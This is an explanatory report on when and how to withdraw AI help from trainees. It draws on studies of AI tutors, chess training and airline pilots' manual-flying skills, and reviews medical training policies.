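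Hou and colleagues examined 515 occasions on which the tutor reduced its help. Only 282 followed an answer to the tutor's question. On many others, the learner had pasted in a plan or some code. The tutor later had to make 29% of the remaining decisions when the learner's message was about the decision they were stuck on, and 40% when it was about something else. A long, careful reply was no better a sign than a short one that the learner was ready for less help. Before reducing help, a supervisor could likewise check whether a resident's impressive answer addresses the question that was asked.

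An ordinary chatbot may not hold back even when told to. When Teo and colleagues instructed their AI teachers to step in only if truly necessary, the teachers behaved much as before. They also gave too much away when they stepped in. On brain teasers, 14% of their messages revealed the full solution, compared with 5% of those from human volunteers. Across all the subjects tested, the messages helped the simulated student with the current problem but not reliably with a new one that needed the same skill. Hou and colleagues relied less on a model's judgment. They wrote the decisions for each exercise into the software and used a model to judge whether the learner had made progress only when fixed rules could not. But experts would have to write new decisions for every new exercise.

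### Requiring an explanation

An explanation gate lets the AI do all the work but makes trainees explain the AI's work before they can use it. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested one with 78 computing students and recent graduates of coding courses. Participants had 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing university courses. A third worked without AI, a third used Claude freely, and a third used Claude with the gate.

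Whenever people in the last group tried to add Claude's code to their program, a box prompted them to explain how it worked. A second AI graded the explanation from 1 to 5 and asked guiding questions if it scored below 3. On average, these participants saw the box between six and seven times and needed 2.4 attempts each time. Afterwards, the researcher switched off all AI, put a fault into everyone's program and gave them 30 minutes to fix it.

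| | No AI | Unrestricted AI | AI with explanation gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on tests of the application | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Average building time | 88 minutes | 48 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Fixed the fault without AI | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

The gate added about 16 minutes but kept most of the AI's benefit to the application. It also raised the share of people who fixed the fault by 38 percentage points compared with unrestricted AI (95% confidence interval roughly 14 to 63 points). The gate group did about as well as the people without AI, so there is no sign that explaining AI code taught more than writing code.

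However, the test favoured the gate group. The question in the box was specifically about how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the data the application keeps in memory, and the fault was in that part of the program. The gate group had therefore practised explaining the part that later broke. A fault elsewhere would have shown whether they understood the whole program or only that part. The repair task also came immediately after the building task, so it did not test retention.

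The gate required explanations of the same standard from the first piece of code to the last, and 72% of the group initially found it annoying or an obstacle. Sankaranarayanan suggests lowering the demands as learners improve. A firm might ask a new programmer to explain every substantial change, then only a random sample once the programmer can reliably fix faults without AI.

### Letting the learner decide

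Trainees who control their own help can ask for it only when they are stuck, but a 12-week chess study suggests that many will ask too often. The researchers, Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani (Knowledge at Wharton, *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*), recruited 216 chess-club members who had trained for at least a year. About half were aged 18 or younger. These participant details come from Glessmer (2026), *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*.

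In *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, all the players trained on the same platform, which alerted them to important positions without revealing the best move. After they moved, it told them whether they had found the best move and explained it if they had not. A randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move before they moved.

*How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, by Poulidis in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that players who could press a button for AI help improved by 30% over 12 weeks, while those without the button improved by 64%. Players with the button used it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last, even though they knew they were relying on it too much. They also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said pressing the button made training less rewarding.

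This is strong evidence against giving learners a button that reveals the answer, but weaker evidence against learner control in general, because the button changed both who controlled the help and what help was available. The other players never saw the best move before choosing their own. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a third group that sometimes saw the best move in advance, at times set by the platform. Some of the loss may also be due to playing fewer games.

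Poulidis reports that the harm came from asking for moves that players could have found with effort, while requests in very easy or very hard positions mattered little. This finding is less secure than the comparison between the two groups because players chose when to ask for help. It fits the idea of a zone in which help does the most good, but only if the learner still does part of the work. More motivated players lost less, but more skilled players did not.

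Other experiments give more support to learner control. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports two five-week experiments with 387 physics students. When the system was compulsory, low-achieving students gained 0.67 standard deviations from its hints, while high-achieving students had no significant gain and became worse at managing their own learning. When students could ask for help when they wanted it, high achievers gained 0.38 standard deviations. This suggests giving trainees more control as they improve. The chess players' skill did not protect them, perhaps because their button gave answers instead of hints. Contractor and Reyes also found a benefit from free access to AI, but their students used it for only one session, which was too short for requests to rise steadily as they did among the chess players.

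### Showing learners how they use AI

Software can show learners what they are handing over to the AI instead of taking control away from them. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues tested this in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) with 704 British adults, who practised ten fraction problems and then solved six without help. During practice, most had an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and complete answers only on request.

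After each practice problem, some learners saw a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for next. This is called metacognitive feedback because it is about the learner's own thinking. Other learners earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, but only 1 point if they had asked for the complete answer.

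| Group | Practice problems on which they asked for the answer | Solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

The feedback made people who had asked for one answer less likely to ask again on the next problem (56% did, compared with 70% without feedback), but it did not stop them from asking the first time. People who got feedback solved five or six percentage points more of the test problems than those who had AI without feedback. The researchers had predicted this direction, which makes the result more credible, but the 95% confidence interval just includes no effect. Even with feedback, people did about as well as those who had never had AI. The points made no clear difference to answer requests or test results, though they had no monetary value.

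Feedback of this kind is easy to provide, and it leaves help available to someone who is stuck. But the chess players already knew they were relying on AI too much, and their requests still doubled. Even if a message works for ten fraction problems, trainees on a ward may click past it after three months. A longer trial could measure whether its effect lasts.

### A rotation with built-in fading

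A hospital could combine these rules in an eight-week emergency medicine rotation. Every resident would write down a diagnosis and the main alternatives before opening the AI. In the first weeks, the AI would give its own list and explain how it differed from the resident's. Once a week, the resident would diagnose several old cases in a supervised room without AI, and only those answers would count towards the estimate of mastery.

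A resident who passed the threshold for chest pain would stop getting the list. The AI would still check the resident's diagnosis and, if it disagreed, would say only that something deserved another look, like the alerts on the chess platform. If the resident could not find the problem, the AI would give a hint and then the answer. If the resident later made mistakes on the weekly cases, the AI would go back to giving full explanations. The supervisor would still make any formal decision to let the resident work more independently, since written cases do not test how well the resident talks to patients or examines them.

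Parts of this plan have some experimental support, but the combination is only a proposal. To use knowledge tracing properly, the hospital would need results from many earlier residents to estimate the slip, guess and learning rates. Until it had them, a simple rule, such as requiring four correct unaided cases out of five, would be easier to defend than a precise-looking probability.

### Where fading breaks down

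A hospital can withdraw its own AI, but residents can still use other AI tools on their phones. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off an AI tutor's restrictions when given the option. Kadir acknowledges that a learner whose AI coach is blocked can open another application. An explanation gate has the same weakness, because another chatbot can write the explanation.

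Secret help also inflates the estimate of mastery. If residents use AI on a quarter of the cases they are meant to do alone, the chance of a correct answer without mastery in the earlier example rises from 0.20 to 0.35. Three correct answers should then raise the estimate only to 0.93, just short of the threshold, but a program that did not account for the cheating would still show 0.99. Supervising a few short tests is more realistic than policing months of practice.

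Work on a ward is also less orderly than a set of fraction problems. A resident may see ten heart attacks in a rotation and no torn aorta, so a high score for chest pain may mean only that they can recognise heart attacks. The AI should return to giving fuller help whenever a resident meets an unfamiliar kind of case, even late in training. Before the help ends, hospitals could use simulated cases to test residents on rare but dangerous conditions they might not otherwise have met.

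The strictest limit on withdrawing AI help is that patients and clients need the best help available today, even when working without AI would teach the trainee more. Often, the trainee can try the task alone before AI is used. A junior lawyer can draft a contract clause alone, and a partner can run it through an AI before the client sees it. The client loses only some time, and the junior learns what the draft missed. When minutes matter, as with a suspected stroke, a hospital should not delay useful AI advice to give a resident practice. Residents can practise that decision without AI in a simulator.

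## How pilots learn to fly by hand before relying on automation

Airline pilots learn to fly by hand before they learn to manage automation. Ke and colleagues propose a similar order for doctors. Studies of working pilots suggest that early training by hand gives them a lasting foundation, but they still lose precision without recent practice, and their mental skills seem to fade faster than their physical ones.

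### From the first lesson to the airline cockpit

On the traditional path, a student first learns to hold height, speed and heading by hand, and flies a circuit of the airfield alone after perhaps 10 to 20 hours. Longer solo trips and instrument training follow. Many training aircraft now have an autopilot, but students have to be able to do all this without one. Airline automation comes after flight school. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) describes how it changes the pilot's job from handling an aircraft to managing it.

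In *Crediting of theoretical knowledge*, the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, lists minimums of 750 hours of classroom teaching and 195 hours of flying training for a continuous course that takes a beginner to the co-pilot's seat. Up to 55 of the 195 hours may be in a simulator, which leaves at least 140 in real aircraft. Students must spend 70 hours in command, although an instructor may be on board for up to 55 of them. They also need 115 hours of instrument time, including 15 hours learning to work as a crew. They take one flying test for the commercial licence and another, in a multi-engine aircraft, for flying on instruments.

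Next, the pilot trains for one type of airliner, mostly in a simulator. The pilot now normally flies using the flight management computer, which stores the route, and the autopilot, which follows it. The pilot also gets a flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show which way to steer. A pilot who follows the bars moves the controls by hand, but a computer determines the movements. Hou and colleagues similarly distinguished between doing the work and making the decisions for programmers.

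Pilots call flying without the autopilot or the flight director "flying on raw data." To qualify on a new airliner type in Europe, they must pass a test that includes one instrument approach on raw data and another flown by hand with one engine out. Pilots who pass then start carrying passengers under supervision. In the United States, most new first officers also need 1,500 hours of flying experience first, which many gain by teaching beginners in small aircraft.

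### The multi-crew pilot licence

In 2006 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for aviation, approved a licence that introduces airline procedures much earlier in training. Rosenkrans (2014), in *Bright Prospects*, calls it ICAO's first new licence in 50 years. The licence's designers thought that counting hours of experience was holding back better training. According to the training company CAE, as reported by FlightGlobal, a traditional course aims to meet the minimum requirements of a licence, while the new one aims to prepare someone for the job.

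In the new system, hand flying still comes first. The European syllabus, reproduced by Armenia's legal database ARLIS, requires at least 240 hours of real and simulated flying in four phases, starting with core flying skills. Singapore's regulator, CAAS, explains in *AC FCL 9(1)* that trainees develop those skills in real aircraft during the initial stage, and that the rest of the course relies heavily on simulators. At Etihad Airways, cadets spend seven hours learning basic hand flying in a training device before the first phase begins.

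The new licence reduces time in real aircraft, especially time flying alone. Rosenkrans reports ICAO's first data on 586 trainees from 15 programmes. They averaged 286 hours of training, of which only about 85 seem to have been in real aircraft. The licence is also narrower, because its holders need additional training before they can fly on instruments without a second pilot, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Multi pilot licence for aeroplanes*.

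In the early results, all but one of the programmes that reported results had a 100% pass rate, and the other had 98%. Some captains had been apprehensive about flying with the graduates but came to prefer them to traditionally trained first officers. ICAO recorded about 21 cases in which graduates had trouble with a manoeuvre during their first airline flights. Graduates also had difficulty managing their workload, landing and, to ICAO's surprise, monitoring the flight while cruising.

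These figures don't show that the new order is better. ICAO did not collect data on how many trainees dropped out, so the 100% pass rate covers only those who reached the final check. Airlines had also helped select the trainees, who might have done well on any course. ICAO also had no data on how graduates performed as captains, who make the final decisions. A fairer test would be to randomly assign cadets to the two courses, then compare their raw-data flying and their handling of unfamiliar faults several years later.

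### Moving the controls and keeping track of the flight

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested hand control separately from the thinking that flying requires. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator into Memphis, an airport most of them did not know. They flew some parts with full automation, some by hand with the flight director, and some on raw data. All 16 said they had practised raw-data flying thoroughly when they first trained, but only two still practised it even occasionally.

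Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact. Flying on raw data, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses during the arrival. They had more trouble controlling speed, particularly in a missed approach, when the crew gives up on a landing and climbs away.

The researchers then took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to navigate with charts and radio beacons, a skill none of them still practised.

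| Task without the computer | Pilots who made a serious error (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 |
| Stay above the minimum height | 3 |
| Identify where to abandon the approach | 7 |
| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but often failed to check the chart or figure out where they were and what came next. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science.

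The researchers also secretly disabled the cockpit's fault warnings and introduced three faults. Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many did not follow up. When one altimeter lagged, five of the 16 pilots never compared it with the others, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning, and eight triggered it at least four times.

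A similar fault led to the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airliner's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose until the wings stalled. The crew did not recover from the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots lose the mental skills when they stop following what the automation is doing. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). But the study had only 16 pilots, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.1 to 0.8. Tiredness or a lack of interest in the experiment could also explain the correlation.

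The study also can't show how much skill these pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them on the same tasks years earlier. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer made this kind of before-and-after comparison in a 1971 experiment. They trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' hand control held up well, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

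Casner and colleagues caution that their reassuring result for hand control assumes that pilots mastered it at the start, and may not hold if training puts less emphasis on that skill. This caution may be the most important part of their study for deciding when to introduce automation. A related concern, which Friedrich (2021) traces to a 1995 study by Veillette, is that pilots who begin in a highly automated cockpit may never get the chance to develop much manual skill. Studies of pilots who trained by hand can't show how likely this never-skilling is.

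### Recent practice and total experience

*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) tested 66 airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator. They flew an approach on raw data with one engine shut down, then had to abandon the landing because the cloud was lower than reported. Although none had failed the licence check they took just beforehand, the examiners rated 22% of them as tolerable but notably weaker than the rest.

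The number of approaches pilots had flown by hand in the past month predicted their performance, but their total flying hours did not. Recent practice was most strongly related to how steadily they held their speed. Its correlation with variation in speed was −0.44, so it would account for about a fifth of the differences between pilots on that measure.

Pilots who had spent more of their careers in less automated aircraft still made smaller, more refined control movements, mainly when they abandoned the landing on one engine. Ebbatson thinks this was because they could anticipate what the aircraft would do. But they did not follow the intended path or hold their speed more accurately, so early experience does not seem to have replaced the need for recent practice.

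The result for recent practice has two weaknesses. Ebbatson tested dozens of relationships, so some would look significant by chance. Pilots also had some choice in how often they flew by hand, and good pilots may choose to do it more often. Several told Ebbatson that switching off the automation risked a sloppy flight, while leaving it on risked losing the skill.

Comparing pilots on different routes partly avoids this problem, since the route largely determines how often they land. In a 2014 study, Haslbeck and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers at a European airline. The airline chose nearly all of them at random, so confident volunteers should not have dominated the sample. The pilots had to land on raw data after the autopilot failed in a simulator. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits used in licence tests, and the captains'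 typical deviations from the ideal path were more than twice as large as the first officers'.

The captains were also 20 years older on average and had left flight school 20 years earlier. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, separated these factors better by testing 126 pilots from the same two ranks on both kinds of route. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, describe the groups in detail.

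| Group | Pilots | Average flying hours | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

Route type predicted performance best, with long-haul pilots flying less accurately than short-haul pilots. Time since flight school can't easily explain the difference, because the short-haul captains had finished about six years before the long-haul first officers. Total experience can't explain it either, because the long-haul pilots had more of it at each rank.

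Some of the gap between short-haul and long-haul pilots might come from the aircraft, even though Airbus designed the two types to handle alike and the licensing limits are the same for both. The short-haul pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator, while the long-haul pilots flew a simulator of the A340, which weighs more than four times as much. To rule out the aircraft as a cause, researchers would have to test both groups in the same type or follow pilots as they move from one kind of route to the other.

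Haslbeck and Hoermann conclude that pilots' hand-flying skills decline, whereas Casner and colleagues found them mostly intact. Much of the difference comes from the standards they used. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and Hoermann's Airbus experiments used the licensing limit of one dot, roughly half that distance. A long-haul pilot can therefore fail the stricter standard and still meet the looser one.

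*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) also used a strict standard, the level required for an airline transport licence. Thirty airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below that level. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, the pilots also overrated their own skills. Their self-ratings, like those of the novice programmers who overestimated what they had learned with ChatGPT, were a poor guide to whether they needed more practice.

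### A hard landing at East Midlands

Ebbatson describes an accident, taken from a 2002 report by British investigators, that shows how these weaknesses can combine. The crew of an Airbus A321 returning to Nottingham East Midlands airport in fairly good weather chose to fly the approach by hand. They switched off the autopilot and automatic thrust but kept the flight director on. They had not selected its approach mode, so its bars gave no cue to descend. By the time the crew noticed, the aircraft was slightly too high.

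The crew turned off the flight director and continued on raw data. The height error was small, and there was enough distance left to correct it. But the pilot could not hold the aircraft steady. It swung from side to side or up and down around the guidance beam, and its speed fell too low. To slow the descent just before the runway, the pilot had to raise the nose unusually high, and the tail struck the ground. The aircraft had been in working order, and the investigators considered the pilot's inadequate manual flying a significant cause of the damage.

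The crew made two mistakes, either of which would probably have been harmless alone. The first was in managing the automation, and they caught it late because they were following the flight director bars instead of asking whether the aircraft should be descending. The second was in hand flying, especially speed control, which Ebbatson found to be the part of flying most closely linked to recent practice.

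The accident also shows that practicing manual flying on real flights can be dangerous. The crew flew by hand on an ordinary flight in suitable weather, as advocates of manual practice recommend, and damaged an airliner whose equipment could have landed it safely. Practice during real work is safe only for someone who is still fairly competent, so a very rusty pilot should regain the skill in a simulator first. The same would apply to a doctor who has not read a scan without AI for a year.

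### What regulators require and advise

Regulators try to prevent this decline by requiring recent experience, training and regular tests. Before carrying passengers, pilots in Europe and the United States must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. This is a low minimum. The long-haul captains studied by Haslbeck and colleagues averaged more than three landings a month, yet a quarter of them flew outside the licensing limits. A pilot can also meet the requirement with the autopilot on until shortly before touchdown.

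Airlines must send their pilots back to the simulator regularly. The pilots in Haslbeck and colleagues' study went four times a year, but the captains' last two sessions had focused on operational decisions, while the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying. This may explain part of the gap between the two groups, and it suggests that what pilots do in the sessions matters more than how many they attend.

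After several loss-of-control accidents, regulators required pilots to train in specific skills. A European regulation made training in preventing and recovering from upsets compulsory in professional pilot courses and many type-rating courses that began on or after 20 December 2019. In an upset, an aircraft unintentionally enters an extreme situation, such as a steep bank or a stall. Since 2019, American airlines have had to give pilots simulator training in flying by hand at low speed, with unreliable airspeed readings, and through an instrument departure and arrival.

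Regulators mostly give advice about hand flying on ordinary flights. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines in 2013 to encourage it when conditions are suitable, and covered the subject again in broader guidance in 2022. ICAO lists manual control and the use of automation as separate competencies, so an instructor can rate a pilot as good at one and weak at the other. None of these documents specifies how many approaches a pilot must fly by hand with passengers on board.

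Pilots may ignore advice to fly by hand because airlines monitor their flights. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid hand flying because they don't want to trigger alerts in the system that checks recorded flight data. Most participants thought simulator training alone was not enough. An airline could reduce pilots' worry about alerts by letting them declare a practice approach in good weather and treating small deviations as training material. Hospitals and law firms could create the same problem if they judged trainees on speed and accuracy but expected them to choose to work without AI.

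### Software that assesses a pilot's flying

The same recorded data could help teach pilots. Halldale reports an analysis at one large airline in which 30% of pilots moved the rudder back and forth excessively after disconnecting the autopilot on an approach. An instructor could easily miss this. In Ebbatson's simulator, the examiners had a poor view of the rudder pedals, and their ratings for the approach were not clearly related to how pilots used the pedals.

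Ebbatson also built a statistical model that judged pilots from four measurements, including how steadily they held their speed and how they moved the controls. It agreed with the examiners on about 90% of pilots, but a model that rated every pilot as good would have agreed on about 78%. It also missed a quarter of the weaker pilots, the ones an airline most needs to find. Ebbatson tested the model on the same pilots used to build it, so it would probably do worse with new ones.

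Haslbeck and colleagues suggest in their 2018 paper that computers could give pilots feedback on their control habits. In their data, pilots who mostly moved the stick in one direction at a time stayed closer to the ideal path than those who often combined two directions. Flight instructors already recommend moving the stick in one direction at a time on Airbus aircraft. But skilled pilots may need fewer combined movements because they are skilled, in which case teaching the habit would not make anyone more skilled.

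An AI instructor or automated debriefing that relied on these measurements would carry the risk seen in the McGill surgery trials, where students improved on what the AI tutor coached but became slower than the experts. A flight school could test for this by randomly assigning cadets to debriefings with or without the software's analysis. A few months later, examiners who did not know the cadets' groups could test them on a different approach with an unexpected fault. Without the fault, the test would measure only hand control, which Casner and colleagues' results suggest is not the skill most at risk.

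### How far the comparison carries

Pilots have long learned to fly by hand before relying on automation, but nobody has shown that this order is best. Researchers have not randomly assigned beginners to learn with an autopilot from the first lesson, so the risk of never-skilling, in which trainees who rely on automation from the start never develop the underlying skill, remains largely untested.

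Flying by hand is also easier to define and measure than most professional judgment. A radio beam marks the correct path to the runway, and a needle on a dotted scale shows how far the pilot has strayed from it. A rule as exact as "within one dot" would be hard to write for a list of diagnoses or a legal memo.

Autopilots are more predictable than language models and usually sound an alarm when they reach their limits, so pilots can learn a manageable list of failures and practise each one. An AI that leaves a torn aorta off its list of possible diagnoses gives no alarm, and its next error may look quite different. The closest parallel in aviation may therefore be the faults that Casner and colleagues presented with the warnings disabled, which pilots handled worst. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better, perhaps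 because they had rehearsed only a few familiar failures. Medical schools that want students to catch an AI's errors should therefore keep varying the errors students practise on.

Pilots can also repeat an emergency in a simulator as often as they need. Programmers come closest, because they can break and repair a copy of a program. Lawyers can redraft an old contract. Doctors can work through written cases and operate on simulators, but both reproduce a sick patient much less faithfully than a flight simulator reproduces an airliner.

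Pilots are checked every year, and a regulator can ground those who fail. Few doctors or lawyers face anything like this after they qualify, and most programmers never need a licence. Researchers discovered the Polish endoscopists' lower detection rate without AI by going back through the records. If hospitals required doctors to qualify by hand before relying on automation but did not copy the recurring checks, they would have no routine way to notice such a decline.

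## What medical, legal and computing bodies require and recommend

Aviation regulators decide what pilots must be able to do by hand and keep testing them on it. Medical, legal and computing bodies have published a great deal about AI since 2023, but none of the main national ones appears to require trainees to work unaided before they work with AI. A few hospitals, universities and teachers have introduced this sequence locally, but they disagree about what trainees should have to demonstrate before using AI.

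Most of what professional bodies have published about AI in training is advice, and there is no penalty for ignoring advice or opinion. But a resident who breaks a hospital's binding policy can face discipline, and a school that fails an accreditation standard can lose its accreditation, which may leave its graduates unable to get a licence.

### Entrustment and the scale of supervision

Medicine already has a method for deciding when a trainee needs less help. In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed dividing a doctor's work into entrustable professional activities, or EPAs. An EPA is a complete piece of work, such as admitting a patient with chest pain, that a supervisor can hand over to a trainee who has shown they can do it. The supervisor decides how much supervision the trainee needs next time instead of giving a mark.

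| Level | What the trainee may do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Watch |
| 2 | Do the task with the supervisor in the room |
| 3 | Do the task with the supervisor quickly available |
| 4 | Do the task alone |
| 5 | Supervise others doing it |

The same resident might be at level 4 for pneumonia and level 2 for chest pain.

The Core EPAs for Entering Residency, which AAMC's *Competency-Based Medical Education (CBME)* lists among its past projects, applied the idea to medical students. The 2014 list has 13 activities that graduates should be able to do on their first day of residency with a supervisor nearby. One is ranking the possible diagnoses after seeing a patient. The list predates chatbots, so it does not distinguish a graduate who can rank diagnoses alone from one who needs an AI.

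A residency programme could make that distinction by rating each resident's unaided work and using the rating to decide how the resident uses AI. A rule for chest pain might look like this:

| Unaided level | How the resident uses AI |
|---|---|
| 2 | Only together with the supervisor, who first hears the resident's own list of causes |
| 3 | After writing their own list, with the supervisor reviewing any disagreement |
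| 4 | Freely, but with some cases each month diagnosed without it |

This rule is only an illustration, and its effect on learning is unknown. It would at least protect patients, because the residents with the least access to AI would have a supervisor in the room who could still consult it.

The rating would have to come from cases the resident had diagnosed without AI, which ordinary ward work does not guarantee.

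A 2025 article by Gin and colleagues, included in the AAMC's reading list on AI, proposes entrustable professional activities (EPAs) for AI systems. Educators would decide which tasks to trust an AI with, much as they do for trainees. A hospital would then judge both the resident and the software for every task.

### Accreditors and associations in the United States

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits American residency programmes. Its *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) is a proposed major revision of the rules those programmes share. The council posted it for comment on 8 September, with a proposed effective date of 1 July 2028.

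Two of the competencies in the draft mention AI. Programmes would have to teach and assess residents' ethical use of technology such as AI, and their ability to use it to provide good care. Neither competency specifies when to introduce AI.

The draft is more detailed about independence. Each programme would need a written policy on how it judges whether a resident is ready for less supervision, and on when a supervisor must be present. Faculty would have to observe residents directly. A committee of at least three faculty members who know the residents well would review their assessments at least twice a year and advise the programme director, who makes the final decision.

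A programme could use this system to decide when residents start using AI, without waiting for a national rule, by writing a standard for unaided performance into its supervision policy. But the provisions on supervision and assessment do not require anyone to turn off the AI when assessing a resident, so a resident who used AI on every case could pass every review based on assisted performance.

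A change proposed in the ACGME draft could make it harder for programmes to delay AI. Programmes must currently give residents ready access to reference material. The draft would replace reference material with decision support materials and evidence-based guidelines. The provision does not mention AI, but many hospitals would probably count a diagnostic chatbot as decision support. A programme that withheld one from first-year residents might have to explain why.

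The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME) accredits the schools that award the MD degree. Its standards require schools to develop students' critical judgment, match students' responsibilities to their level of training, and directly observe how they take a history and examine a patient. These standards favour some unaided work, because an AI cannot feel a patient's abdomen for the student. The standards do not specify when students may use AI to interpret their findings.

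The AAMC and the American Medical Association (AMA) jointly sponsor the LCME, but their own statements on AI are advisory. AAMC's *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, last updated in July 2025, sets out seven principles, including human judgment, transparency, data privacy and regular evaluation of AI tools. The AAMC calls them "foundational yet flexible for local settings", and none recommends that trainees work unaided before using AI.

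The third principle, equal access to AI, can conflict with some of the rules for withdrawing or delaying help. Giving AI to every student in the third year treats them all alike, but if a school waits until each student can work alone, the weakest students will get it last, and they may include those who would benefit most from explanations. A school could avoid the problem by restricting finished answers and giving everyone explanations from the start.

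Many medical schools have added AI to their curricula without waiting for a settled view on when to introduce it. AAMC's *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* reports that the share of American and Canadian medical schools with AI in their curricula rose from 53% in 2023 to 77% in 2024. These figures reveal little about when students are introduced to AI, since a single lecture on AI and a year of supervised practice with it could both count. The association has since published *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, a national framework of the skills learners need to use AI safely and effectively.

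The AMA concentrates on doctors who have already qualified. In 2026 it introduced case-based courses to help physicians evaluate, implement and oversee AI. Its *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* distinguishes AI as a supporting tool from the practice of medicine. This puts responsibility on physicians but does not settle how future physicians should learn to exercise that responsibility.

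AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care* (2026) reports that two educators and an AI expert, speaking at the association's annual meeting in November, urged medical schools to change quickly what they teach and to focus on physicians' distinctively human skills. This is opinion, and a school could follow it either by cutting unaided diagnosis to make room for communication or by protecting diagnosis as one of those human skills.

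### Hospitals that allow programmes to delay AI

In August 2025, *A Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* noted that residency training lacked practical frameworks for AI. Oregon Health & Science University adopted a binding policy in December 2025 and revised it in February 2026.

OHSU's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Graduate Medical Education* (2026) allows each residency programme to restrict or prohibit hospital-approved AI tools until a trainee reaches "pre-determined educational milestones". It also requires trainees to acquire knowledge and skills both with and without AI. This policy comes closest to the order Ke and colleagues propose for medical education, in which students show independent reasoning before they work with AI.

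OHSU's policy allows this order but does not require it. One programme might delay an AI that suggests diagnoses until the second year, while another might allow it from the first day. OHSU also lets programmes choose the milestones and does not require them to assess residents without AI. If supervisors rate the milestones on ordinary ward work, residents could reach them with help from some other AI.

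OHSU also requires trainees to disclose AI's part in their work when they speak to supervisors. Its example is a resident who tells the team that an AI generated the list of diagnoses the resident is presenting. This disclosure would make it much easier for a supervisor using DEFT-AI to separate the resident's reasoning from the software's. But residents who expect lower ratings for disclosing AI use have a reason not to, even though breaking the policy can lead to discipline.

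Western Michigan University's medical school has published guidance with a similar-sounding condition. Under its *Residents and Fellows*, residents may have to demonstrate competence in AI before they use some AI tools independently. They would need to understand what the tool can do, interpret its output, and know about bias and other risks.

Testing whether residents understand AI is different from testing whether they have reached a clinical milestone. A resident could explain why language models make things up and still be unable to list the causes of chest pain. Another might know the causes but not that the AI sees only what someone types into it. The experiments on checking AI suggest that the resident who lacks the clinical knowledge is more likely to miss something the AI left out, because general warnings about error have done little to help people catch particular errors. A programme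 that wants its residents to supervise AI should test both kinds of competence, and OHSU's rule allows it to require the clinical kind first.

Other medical schools recommend an order without enforcing it. *Questions on AI in education*, a newsletter article from the University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health, favours "protecting space for active problem-solving early in training". It also describes courses elsewhere that introduce AI early. At the University of Virginia, students in a foundational clinical course use AI alongside traditional resources to build lists of diagnoses and treatment plans. Students at Johns Hopkins work through AI-generated cases and then defend their decisions in a dialogue with the AI. The Johns Hopkins exercise protects problem-solving as the article recommends, because students decide before they discuss the case with the AI. The Virginia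 course does so only if students write their own lists before they open the AI.

### Britain and Canada

The General Medical Council (GMC) licenses British doctors and approves their training curricula. It has not set a stage of training at which AI use should begin. It holds doctors responsible for decisions they make with AI, under the same professional standards as any other decision. *Good medical practice*, its main statement of those standards, requires doctors to recognise and work within the limits of their competence, which a trainee who has always used AI may not know.

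British physicians in training are already rated by entrustment, meaning how much supervision they need. The internal medicine curriculum that the royal colleges of physicians introduced in 2019 uses four levels, from observing to acting unsupervised, and a panel reviews each trainee's progress every year. The colleges could ask supervisors to record whether a trainee used AI in the work being rated. This record would show how much of the evidence for a trainee's independence came from AI-assisted work, without restricting anyone's use of AI.

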